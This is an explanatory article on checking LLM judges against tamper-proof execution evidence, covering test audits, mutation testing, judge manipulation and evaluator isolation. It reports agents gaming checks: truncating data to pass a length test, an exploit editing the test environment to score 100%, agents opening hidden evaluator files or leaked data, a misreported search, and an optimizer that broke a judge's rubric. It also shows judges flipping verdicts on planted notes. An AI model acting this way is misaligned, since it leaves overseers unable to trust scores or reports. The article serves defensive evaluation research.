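# Checking an automated judge against execution evidence that the judged model cannot write

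## The judge, the model it judges and evidence from outside

An automated judge is a program, usually a large language model, that reads what another model has produced and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score. Researchers also call the judge a verifier, a grader, an evaluator or a reward model. The judged model is the model or agent whose work the judge scores. Developers train models on these scores, use them to pick one answer out of many, and check them before releasing a new version.

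Judges make mistakes, and one way to find out how many is to compare their verdicts with execution evidence. Execution evidence is the result of running code or inspecting the state of a system afterwards, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether a file exists, or what a database contains once an agent has finished. Even a well-informed opinion about the output does not count.

### The loop

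One example of a judged model is a coding agent, a language model that reads a bug report and edits the code in a software repository. The set of changes it makes is called a patch. The judge reads the patch and the bug report and returns a verdict, which affects what happens next.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict serves as a reward, and training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards for the group more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers.

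Selection does not change the model. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the system submits the one the judge prefers. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one judge for both selection and training. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of tasks Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software repair tasks. Using it as the reward in training gave a result 3 points better than using test results as the reward.

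Some agents rewrite their own code. A judge's verdicts on the new version's attempts can also determine whether the surrounding system keeps that version or returns to the old one.

### Why use a judge at all

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes human annotation as slow, costly and inconsistent between annotators, which matters most when grading has to run continuously during training. Fixed metrics that compare an output with a reference answer are fast, but they need a task with a definable right answer. A language model can quickly apply written grading instructions to open-ended work.

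Code can still need a judge, because often there are no tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) observes that most tasks collected from real-world use arrive without any checking program, and that such a task cannot enter a self-improvement loop until someone writes one. Where tests do exist, each task may need its own isolated environment to run them. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) contrasts this with a judge that runs nothing and is therefore lighter to operate. Tests also return only a pass or fail, which does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and even a patch that passes every test in a suite can fail on an input that the suite leaves out.

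A judge that only reads text may not have access to files, database records or the results of execution. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a booking agent, which can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. The transcript would look fine, and only the database would show that the booking was still active.

### Evidence the judged model cannot write

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, ranks execution feedback above learned judges and places a model's own confidence last. It calls execution feedback "reliable but incomplete" and presents the ranking as a qualitative pattern in the literature rather than a measured result. The ranking is enough to justify checking a judge against execution feedback, though that feedback is fallible.

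An output's reference result is its outcome when executed, or a human label when there is nothing to run. A probe is an output whose reference result is already known. A tester gives it to the judge to check whether the judge's verdict is correct.

The comparison is informative only if the evidence is exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the loop and the judged model cannot write or alter it. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that wrote programs to play Atari games and also wrote the tests for those programs. On Pong, GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect score on its own tests but scored −21.0 in the actual game, where random play scores −20.7. This can happen without any cheating, because tests that share the program's mistaken assumptions, or that cover only easy cases, will pass a bad program.

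Guo and colleagues' remedy is a gate, a rule fixed in advance for accepting or rejecting a proposed change. Their gate runs the old and new programs on the same hidden cases and accepts the new one unless it scores lower than the old one by more than a preset margin. The agent sees only whether the gate accepted the change. A gate for a new judge works the same way, but uses the judge's performance on probes instead of the game score.

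### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has written 1,000 patches, of which 400 pass and 600 fail hidden tests run where the agent cannot alter them. We assume for now that the patches that pass are correct and the rest are wrong. The judge, which has not seen the test results, accepts 360 of the correct patches and 60 of the wrong ones.

| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
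| Judge accepts | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Judge rejects | 40 | 540 | 580 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 360/400 = 0.90 of the correct patches and 60/600 = 0.10 of the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is a false acceptance, or false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection, or false negative. Both error rates happen to be 0.10 in this example.

The Youden index, usually written J, subtracts one acceptance rate from the other:

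J = (share of correct outputs accepted) − (share of wrong outputs accepted) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

A perfect judge has J = 1. At J = 0, a wrong output is as likely to pass as a correct one, so the verdict carries no information. Below zero, wrong outputs are more likely to pass than correct ones.

Someone who uses the accepted patches cares about a different number, the share of them that are correct. Here it is 360/420, or 86%. If false acceptance rises to 0.30 and nothing else changes, the judge accepts 180 wrong patches along with the same 360 correct ones, and the share falls to 360/540, or 67%. J falls to 0.60. A developer who checked only how often the judge accepts correct patches would not notice the change, because that rate is still 0.90.

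A rise of this size is realistic. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, treated the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, as the judge and a much larger test suite as the reference. Across 17 models, the same tests' false acceptance rate ranged from 1.5% on wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% on those from GPT-4o. Language-model judges can do worse. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a judge chosen at random from eight for each call accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.42.

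The share of accepted outputs that are correct also depends on how many were correct to begin with. If only 100 of the 1,000 patches were correct, a judge with the original rates would accept 90 correct patches and 90 wrong ones, so half of what it accepted would be wrong, although J would still be 0.80. This dependence explains an apparent conflict between two findings. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that weaker models produce more false positives, measured as the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar's rates, which are higher for stronger models, measure the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Both findings can hold because a strong model can write few wrong programs, each of them hard to catch.

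### What selection and training do to errors

Used once, the judge in the example makes 60 bad acceptances in 1,000 patches. Selection pushes harder on it. Stroebl and colleagues showed that if a judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, drawing more samples until one passes cannot raise accuracy beyond a limit, whatever the computing budget. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the judge's acceptance rate for correct attempts and f its rate for wrong ones. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the attempts are independent, the chance of submitting a correct answer after N of them is

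S(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. In the example of a single bug that the agent fixes on 40% of its attempts, a = 0.36 and s = 0.42, so the ceiling is 86%. Ten attempts already reach 85%. The chance that at least one of the ten is correct is above 99%, so from then on the judge limits success. With a false acceptance rate of 0.30, the ceiling is 67%, and ten attempts reach it almost exactly.

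Some judge errors do less harm in training, and others do much more. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a judge that errs at random. They found that the model improves when J is above zero, though more slowly as J shrinks, drifts when J is zero, and gets worse when J is below zero. Their experiments on Python programming reproduced the switch at J = 0. On this account, a fall in J from 0.80 to 0.60 does little besides slow training. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But they also report that another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, and that false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J.

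The errors discussed so far do not depend on what the output looks like. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can tolerate a fair amount of noise, but states that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots in the judge. A model can learn to exploit a blind spot. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic tasks rewarded wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". The model solved 0.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. When the same kind of trigger earned the reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another experiment, with a language-model judge that tended to approve stock openings, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

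In the worked example, all 60 wrongly accepted patches might carry a comment claiming that the tests pass. Before training, the false acceptance rate is 0.10, which looks harmless. If the agent learns to add the comment to every patch it writes, the rate on its new patches could approach 1 even though the judge has not changed.

A judge that selects well can still cause this kind of trouble. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training on one judge's scores went smoothly, but training on the other's became unstable and finally collapsed. The second judge was worse at separating solved from unsolved attempts across the whole range, and its scores matched the actual chance of success less well. These weaknesses matter little when a system only needs the top candidate.

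### What the evidence has to satisfy

Outside evidence can reveal errors like these, but its reliability as a check depends on whether it is correct, whether the judged model can influence it, and whether it covers the inputs the judge now receives.

Every figure in the worked example depends on the split into 400 correct and 600 wrong patches. If the hidden tests accept some bad patches, those patches are counted among the 400, and a judge that rightly rejects them scores worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, the larger set behind SWE-bench Verified, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks kept for the Verified set were found to have tests that accepted wrong patches.

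Accurate tests don't help if the agent can change them or the program that reports their result. One exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, because the official checker ran its tests in an environment that the agent's patch could modify and then accepted the output.

Finally, rates measured on 1,000 patches may not hold for other patches, such as those the model writes after further training. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports that a judge of generated images agreed less with an outside panel as training moved the image model away from its starting point. Updating the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and its peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

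Recent systems make these questions pressing because they revise the judge inside the loop. *VeriFine* (2026) alternates between improving a model and improving its judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) replaces a judge partway through a search when a challenger does better on held-out labelled examples. A bad replacement affects every verdict that follows, so the evidence used to choose a replacement seems to need its own check.

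## What running a program can and cannot establish

A unit test runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list, and a test calls it on [3, 1, 2] and expects [1, 2, 3]. If the function returns anything else, it is wrong for that input. If it returns the right list, it can sort that list, but the test doesn't show whether it can handle empty lists or lists with repeated numbers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

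A failed test counts against a program only if the test is correct and the environment running it works. Zhang and colleagues ran the official reference solutions to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In their environment, 22 of the solutions failed their own tests and another 10 produced no verdict. For two of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the verdict on the same patch changed from one run to the next. The researchers excluded all of these tasks because counting the failures would have penalized correct work for a faulty setup.

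### The oracle problem

Someone also has to decide what the right output is. Software engineers call the source of that answer a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the oracle problem. In her classic 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people often write a program because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output against.

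For a patch to a large repository, the usual oracles are the task description and a reference solution, such as the patch that the project's developers accepted. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, explain why neither is enough by comparing three sets of behaviour:

behaviour the tests check ⊆ behaviour the description requires ⊆ behaviour of the reference solution

The reference solution does everything the description requires, but it also includes choices its author happened to make, such as the exact wording of an error message. A test based only on the reference solution may therefore reject a good patch for wording the message differently, while one based only on the description may contain a wrong expectation. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that looked for differences in behaviour between agents' patches and the reference ones. Reviewers could confirm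 that the patch was wrong in only 28.6% of the cases they examined, and they could not tell whether it was right or wrong in most of the others.

### Unit tests, final states and traces

Unit tests suit agents that write code. For agents that change bookings or reorganise files, a checker compares the resulting state of the database or file system with the expected state.

Running a program is much less useful when the right action is to change nothing. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In 24 of them, the reference solution left the database untouched, so an agent that did nothing also passed the database comparison. That comparison was the official checker's only test on 23 of these tasks, so doing nothing earned full marks. On another 33 tasks, the checker rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near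 miss, such as a run with one required step missing. It rejected an average of 53% of the near misses on those 33 tasks and every near miss on the remaining 89.

A final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. A trace records the agent's searches, its tool calls and what they returned. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores traces against fixed rules about which documents an agent must check, which it may read and what dates apply. In one example, the agent must decide whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent might answer yes based on a report dated 12 March. Even if that answer is right, the report did not exist on 5 March, and a check of the answer alone would miss the problem.

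Flynt also describes a case from a simulated company. He asked an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had been created in the Confluence wiki on a certain day. The agent said Jamie had created no such page, and cited a meeting and a different page as evidence. The page did exist, and it was one of eleven documents the rules required the agent to search, but the trace showed the agent had never opened it. Two language-model judges still scored the response 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, and one praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date". The rule-based scores were 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trace.

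The comparison is lopsided because the judges saw only the question and the written response. It shows that judges can mistake a confident account of a search for a real search, but not how well they would do if they also saw the trace. The answer was also wrong, so checking it against the company's records would have exposed the error without the trace. Traces are incomplete too, because they contain only the calls that the software records. A document pasted into the agent's prompt beforehand leaves no entry, and an entry showing that the agent opened a document doesn't prove that the agent used it.

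### How often reference tests are wrong

Tests can be too strict or too lenient, and audits of coding benchmarks have found many of both. An audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified had tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors had chosen problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have overly strict tests, so this rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 16% of the benchmark's problems (about 82 of 500) have such tests, despite the developers' earlier screening. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, OpenAI estimated in 2026 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were faulty.

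Yao and colleagues looked for the opposite error, wrong work that passes. They gave an auditing agent 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, the agent splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests don't check. It then looks for places where the attempt may break a requirement, and for each suspected fault writes a new test that the reference solution must pass and the attempt must fail. A second agent compares the test with the task description and discards it if it checks for something the description doesn't require.

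The audit refuted 1,545 of the attempts that had passed the official tests, or 34.4%. This lowered the share of all 8,862 attempts counted as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%. The refutation rate was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 7.6%, and reached 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

Some of these attempts missed a case. One added a way to assign values to a list in reverse order, which worked unless the user assigned the list to itself, a case the official tests didn't cover. Others look more like cheating. One task required compressed data to be smaller than a baseline, and the official tests compared only the two lengths. The agent's code truncated the data to one byte less than the baseline, which passed the test but made the data impossible to decompress.

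The 34.4% still depends partly on a language model's judgment of whether each new test checked something the task required, although anyone can rerun the tests. A version of the method that audits only a few attempts at each task, then reruns the resulting tests on all the others, suggests how much this judgment matters. On three of the benchmarks, it refuted 1,863 attempts, but only 49.2% of those refutations matched the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

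An agent wrote extra tests from the description, the official tests and the reference solution, without seeing any attempts. These tests caught only 13.4% of what the full audit had refuted on the same three benchmarks. Most faults depended on how a particular attempt was written.

Errors on this scale can badly distort a judge's measured performance. In the worked example, 400 of 1,000 patches passed the hidden tests. Suppose that 34.4% of those 400, or 138, are actually wrong, and that the judge still accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. It will accept 236 of the 262 correct patches and 14 of the 138 wrong ones, or 250 of the 400 in total. A tester who trusts the hidden tests will estimate the judge's acceptance rate for correct patches at about 0.62 instead of 0.90, and its Youden index at about 0.52 instead of 0.80. A judge that missed the same faults as the tests would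 still have a measured acceptance rate of 0.90 and would appear better.

### Planting faults to measure a test suite

Mutation testing estimates how much a test suite misses. The tester copies a program that passes the suite and adds one small fault to the copy, for example by deleting a line or changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". The tester then runs the suite on this altered copy, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the fault, or "killed" the mutant. The tester repeats this for many mutants, and the mutation score is the fraction killed.

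Some changes to a program's code do not affect what it does, so no test can catch them. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) excluded such changes. The researchers started with 31 hardware designs, which engineers write as code and test in simulation. They made four mutants of each design, each with a planted security fault, typically a removed authorisation check or a weakened reset. To ensure that all 124 faults were detectable, they kept a mutant only if they could prove that it behaved differently from the original and from the design's other three mutants, and only if some permitted input made the difference visible in the design's outputs.

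A hand-written test generator, with no AI involved, caught 36 of the 124 faults when each test could run for 32 steps, 75 at 64 steps, and 78 at 128. The last doubling caught only three more faults and left 46 undetected. Running the same general-purpose tests for longer is no substitute for inputs and checks aimed at a particular security property.

Xiao and colleagues also wanted to measure test plans written by language models, but their set-up failed. The AI provider's system accepted 1,857 of 1,860 responses as correctly formatted. The program that had to run the plans accepted only nine, because it enforced a rule about resetting the design that was missing from the models' instructions. Even the sample response the researchers had used to check their set-up broke this rule. They published the failure and rightly drew no conclusion about the models, because a score for those plans would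 mostly have measured the effect of the missing instruction.

Developers more often report coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It is a weaker measure because a test can run a line without checking its result. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which test suites from Pynguin, an automatic test generator, ran 46% of the lines in a set of Python modules but killed only 16% of the mutants.

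A test suite with a good mutation score can still miss real changes to a program, because they are rarely as simple as planted ones. Cheng and colleagues had a model revise eight modules of mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent, and two people checked what each revision did. Of the 470 revisions the researchers kept, 217 changed the program's behaviour and 253 preserved it. The project's own tests rejected 25.3% of the behaviour-changing revisions and none of the others. Suites that the researchers had optimised for coverage and mutation score rejected 59.9% of the behaviour-changing revisions, but also 4.0% of the others. On 129 other modules, suites produced by the same method had killed between 92% and 98% of the mutants on average, depending on which model wrote the suites.

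The oracle in this experiment is the old version of the program. That works for detecting unintended changes, but if the old version has a bug and a test records the buggy output as correct, a revision that fixes the bug will fail that test.

### Checking programs that a model writes

When a task has no tests, a model can write some. Zhang and colleagues give a coding agent the task and its starting environment and ask it to write a program that checks later attempts. The agent sees neither a reference solution nor any attempt, so it must work out what a correct result looks like.

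The resulting programs err mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the programs written by the researchers' own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. On one task, agents running on two other models wrote a guess at the exact answer into their checking programs as the expected value. The guess was wrong, and both programs rejected the reference solution.

Adding more checks can make the verdicts less accurate. The system includes nine rules for writing a checking program. One is to make each check as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong, for instance by checking the type of an error and ignoring its exact message. Without the nine rules, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct runs. Agreement with the official verdicts on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement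 expected by chance.

The official tests on Terminal-Bench more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong work. So when a generated test and an official test disagree, either could be wrong, and some of the generated tests' apparent strictness may be justified. The rejected reference solutions are stronger evidence of error in the generated tests, because the researchers had first confirmed that each solution passed the official tests.

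### Having evidence and using it

Separate execution evidence is still useful when a judge can run code or query a database, because the judge may not follow what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges. In one case, an agent had added 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted all 200 rows and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. The researchers then reran the judge with an added note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found that it had failed. The judge found the same 200 rows and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success, but failed the work, explaining that it was deferring to the expert.

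The full experiment used about 980 items from SWE-bench Verified and four other datasets, which covered databases, file systems, web research and command-line work. Each judge assessed every item three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note that contradicted this verdict. The note was misleading if the judge had been right and corrective if it had been wrong. The reference results came from each dataset's own checking method.

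| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with misleading notes only | Accuracy with misleading and corrective notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

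Opus was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with misleading ones. Qwen had the highest reversal rate on any single dataset, with misleading notes overturning 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on the database tasks. Being able to test the code protected some judges more than others. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet reversed only 3% of its correct verdicts, but Opus reversed 37%. Sonnet had produced the patches in that set, and Brown and colleagues suggest it may favour its own work.

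The researchers had three language models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note. They attributed 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's to what the paper calls over-trust, meaning that the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, but then gave the verdict in the note. Opus was one of the three models making the comparison, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. For both Claude judges, reversals were somewhat more common in longer investigations, so it is doubtful that telling them to look harder would help.

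In a separate test on Sonnet, stating faults as fact in the note had a much larger effect than asking the judge to check for them. But even a remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across the judges and datasets.

A reference result should therefore come directly from the tests or the state check, not from a judge that has seen them. A program that compares 200 rows with 200 expected rows gives the same answer regardless of any claim about what an expert said.

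Warning the judge helps only partly. Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. They wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, and they expect a more general warning to work less well.

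## Keeping the evidence out of the judged model's reach

Even correct tests need protection from the judged model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists "verifier integrity" as a separate concern from whether a check runs reliably and whether it tests the right thing.

A model can compromise the evidence in four ways. It can write the evidence by changing the tests or their recorded results, read it by seeing the test inputs or the scoring code, or infer hidden cases from the scores and error messages it receives. Even without access, it can share the evidence's errors if the same model wrote the tests or if the judge runs on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

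| The model can | Effect on the check | Design that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the tests or results | A pass no longer depends on the output | Separate permissions, so the model cannot change tests, scoring code or results |
| Read the test inputs or scoring code | The score is right for those cases but may not carry over to others | A separate process, so scoring happens where the model cannot look |
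| Infer hidden cases from feedback | Hidden cases gradually become known ones | Restricted return values |
| Share errors with the tests or judge | Common mistakes go unnoticed, and agreement looks like accuracy | Independent authorship |

### Protected Judgment

In program evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. The evaluator is ordinary code, so its scores are execution evidence. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, built a system called EvoTrias around an arrangement they call Protected Judgment, which has three requirements:

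1. Neither the part of the system that directs the search nor the agent that writes the programs can read the evaluator's source code.
2. The evaluator sends back only a standard result: whether the program is valid, its score and some summary metrics.
3. Something outside the agent enforces the boundary.

The agent still gets a public description of the task, including the objective, the constraints and what the metrics mean.

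EvoTrias instructs the agent not to read the evaluator and, where the benchmark allows, runs the evaluator as an isolated service. A separate program checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks attempts to open the evaluator's files. Ai and colleagues publish a log of the program blocking an agent that tried to open them despite its instructions. However, the software skips any rule that crashes and runs the rest, so if the rule guarding the evaluator crashes, only the other protections could remain.

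Agents cannot write their own scores either. The software takes each score from the evaluator's result file, and the command that records an attempt has no field for a score.

Ai and colleagues checked the public code of four earlier systems and found that all four left the evaluator's source readable. OpenEvolve did not direct the model to the source, but did not block access to it. AdaEvolve and EvoX put the source into the prompts of components that suggest new directions, whose suggestions then reached the model writing the programs. CORAL kept answer keys in a private folder, but gave every agent permission to read the scoring code and included instructions that invited it to do so. The CORAL paper nevertheless describes grading code that agents cannot inspect, and *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also calls CORAL's grader hidden. Ai and colleagues were assessing competitors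 to their own system, but anyone can check the code.

### What happens when the evaluator is visible

The same researchers had EvoTrias and two configurations of CORAL write a filter that removes noise from signals, both with the evaluator's source code exposed and with it hidden. They ran each setting three times, then scored the final programs on the evaluator's own signals, on new signals of the same kinds, and on new kinds of signal and noise.

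| System | Evaluator source | Original signals | New signals, same kinds | New kinds of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

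Exposing the evaluator's source raised scores by an average of 0.093 on the original signals but only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. The average gain was 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds, so some of the advantage was real. On the new kinds, one-agent CORAL still scored 0.066 higher with the source exposed. The other two systems scored 0.020 lower, but that difference is too small to rely on. EvoTrias with a hidden evaluator averaged 0.733 on the original signals in these three runs and 0.760 in another three with the same main settings, which is a larger difference.

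The programs give clearer evidence of overfitting. One program from an exposed run works out which of the evaluator's five families a signal belongs to, then applies a procedure tuned for that family. Its comments mention tuning against the evaluator's fixed test signals. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the new kinds. A program from a protected run estimates the noise in each signal and uses the same method for all of them. It scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on the new kinds.

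On a second task, packing 26 circles into a square, exposing the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%. The task requires only one arrangement, so the program has no other cases to fail on. Hiding the evaluator matters more when a few test cases represent a much larger set.

Models may also look for this information. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a scorer worked.

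### Inferring hidden cases from feedback

In AgenticEvolve, a system built by Peng and colleagues, agents write rules for packing items into bins and for scheduling jobs on machines. They can test the rules on cases they generate themselves, but official scoring uses hidden cases. A successful evaluation returns only metrics, but when a program crashes, the agent also receives some of the program's output and a traceback, an error report that lists the files involved.

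The researchers audited all 90 reported runs on these two tasks, searching the recorded code, outputs and model reasoning for signs of improper access. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed where the evaluator was stored, but no run used that information. Agents made three attempts to reconstruct the hidden cases from their scores, and all three failed. One agent claimed to have recovered the hidden sequences of item sizes, but only 1.1% of its values matched, close to the 1.2% expected from random guessing among whole numbers from 20 to 100.

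In two other runs, agents deliberately used failed evaluations to get back the results of their own calculations, although these contained no hidden data.

The audit's reassuring result does not extend to a third task, discovering equations from data. In an earlier run on that task, an error message revealed the evaluator's location, and later programs used that location to find and load training data that this version of the system was not supposed to access. Agents working in parallel could read one another's programs, so the answer then spread to them.

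Peng and colleagues discarded that version's runs and repeated them with restricted feedback. A failed evaluation now returned only the type of error and where it occurred in the agent's program, plus an explanation if the evaluator had rejected the program. The evaluator also began rejecting programs that called file functions or imported anything other than two mathematical libraries. Agents in the repeated runs submitted 14 programs that tried to extract values from the evaluation, but none obtained any data.

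Restricting feedback does not prevent agents from opening the files. The agents' code ran as ordinary processes on the same machine, with no operating-system sandbox to control which files it could open. The audit could only check afterwards whether agents had followed the rules, and it would miss anything absent from the records. Scores also reveal information about the hidden cases. AgenticEvolve returned them unrounded, and even an accept-or-reject answer reveals a little.

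A model can infer a judge's preferences in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one case, the system adopted wording that the judge scored highly, which raised the pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding defects.

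### Errors in common

Hiding the tests does not help if the model and the tests make the same mistakes. In the worked example, the coding agent wrote 600 wrong patches and the judge accepted 60 of them. Suppose the hidden tests also pass 60 wrong patches.

If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the judge will accept about 6 of the 60 patches that the tests missed and 54 of the 540 that they caught. A tester who trusts the tests will measure a false acceptance rate of 54/540, or 10%, which is correct. If the judge and the tests miss the same 60 patches, the judge will reject all 540 that the tests caught, and the measured rate will be zero although the true rate is still 10%.

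Running the judge in a separate process does not change this if it has the same weights as the model that wrote the tests. Someone else has to write the tests or supply the reference results. In Wahi's work on code quality, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. All the agents and judges came from a single model family, so agreement with those labels could partly reflect shared biases. Switching to another family may not be enough, because studies of other families report biases in the same direction, as Wahi notes.

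### PROCTOR, a worked design

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, improves an agent by rewriting its prompt. It has an orchestrator, which runs the tests, and three language-model subagents. A Critic diagnoses why the agent failed, an Optimizer drafts a change to the prompt, and a Teacher, which is itself a judge, grades the draft. Only the orchestrator can use tools, so the subagents cannot run tests, open files or change them. The subagents also start each round with no memory of the previous one.

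Before the Teacher sees a draft, the orchestrator applies four fixed checks. Two limit the number of edits and added examples. The third searches for text telling the agent to read files or run commands. The fourth confirms that the new prompt can still be parsed and specifies the same output format. The Teacher cannot overrule a failed check. If the draft passes and the Teacher approves it, the orchestrator applies it and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate falls and repeated repairs fail, it restores the old prompt.

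PROCTOR also uses a frozen holdout, a set of test cases chosen once at the start and hidden from the subagents. After each round, the orchestrator extracts only the overall pass rate on these cases. On the largest suite, one optimisation pass raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this evidence that the improvement generalises, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. Most of the other holdouts contained four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had none.

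Canary cases are test cases that no honest agent should pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came from a mistake in a 47-case contract suite, where one reference answer treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal legal violation. Agents working in folders that still held earlier results passed all 47 cases, including the faulty one. The same agent set-up scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. Removing the tools may explain some of the drop, but passing the faulty case is strong evidence that the agents had used leaked answers.

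A canary can miss an agent that uses leaked answers on only some cases. It also misses an agent that has seen the test inputs but not the expected answers, because that agent would still fail the canary.

Wahi reports PROCTOR's failures, counting 13 automatic rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds on ten suites. In six of these, the Teacher had approved a change that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others involved drafts with too many examples, because PROCTOR's instructions to its subagents allowed three per draft but its fixed check allowed only one.

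The count also includes an incident that, according to the main account, only a human audit caught. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring software could not read the judge's replies, so it gave every item 3 out of 5 without reporting an error. The 3s were closer on average to the human scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt.

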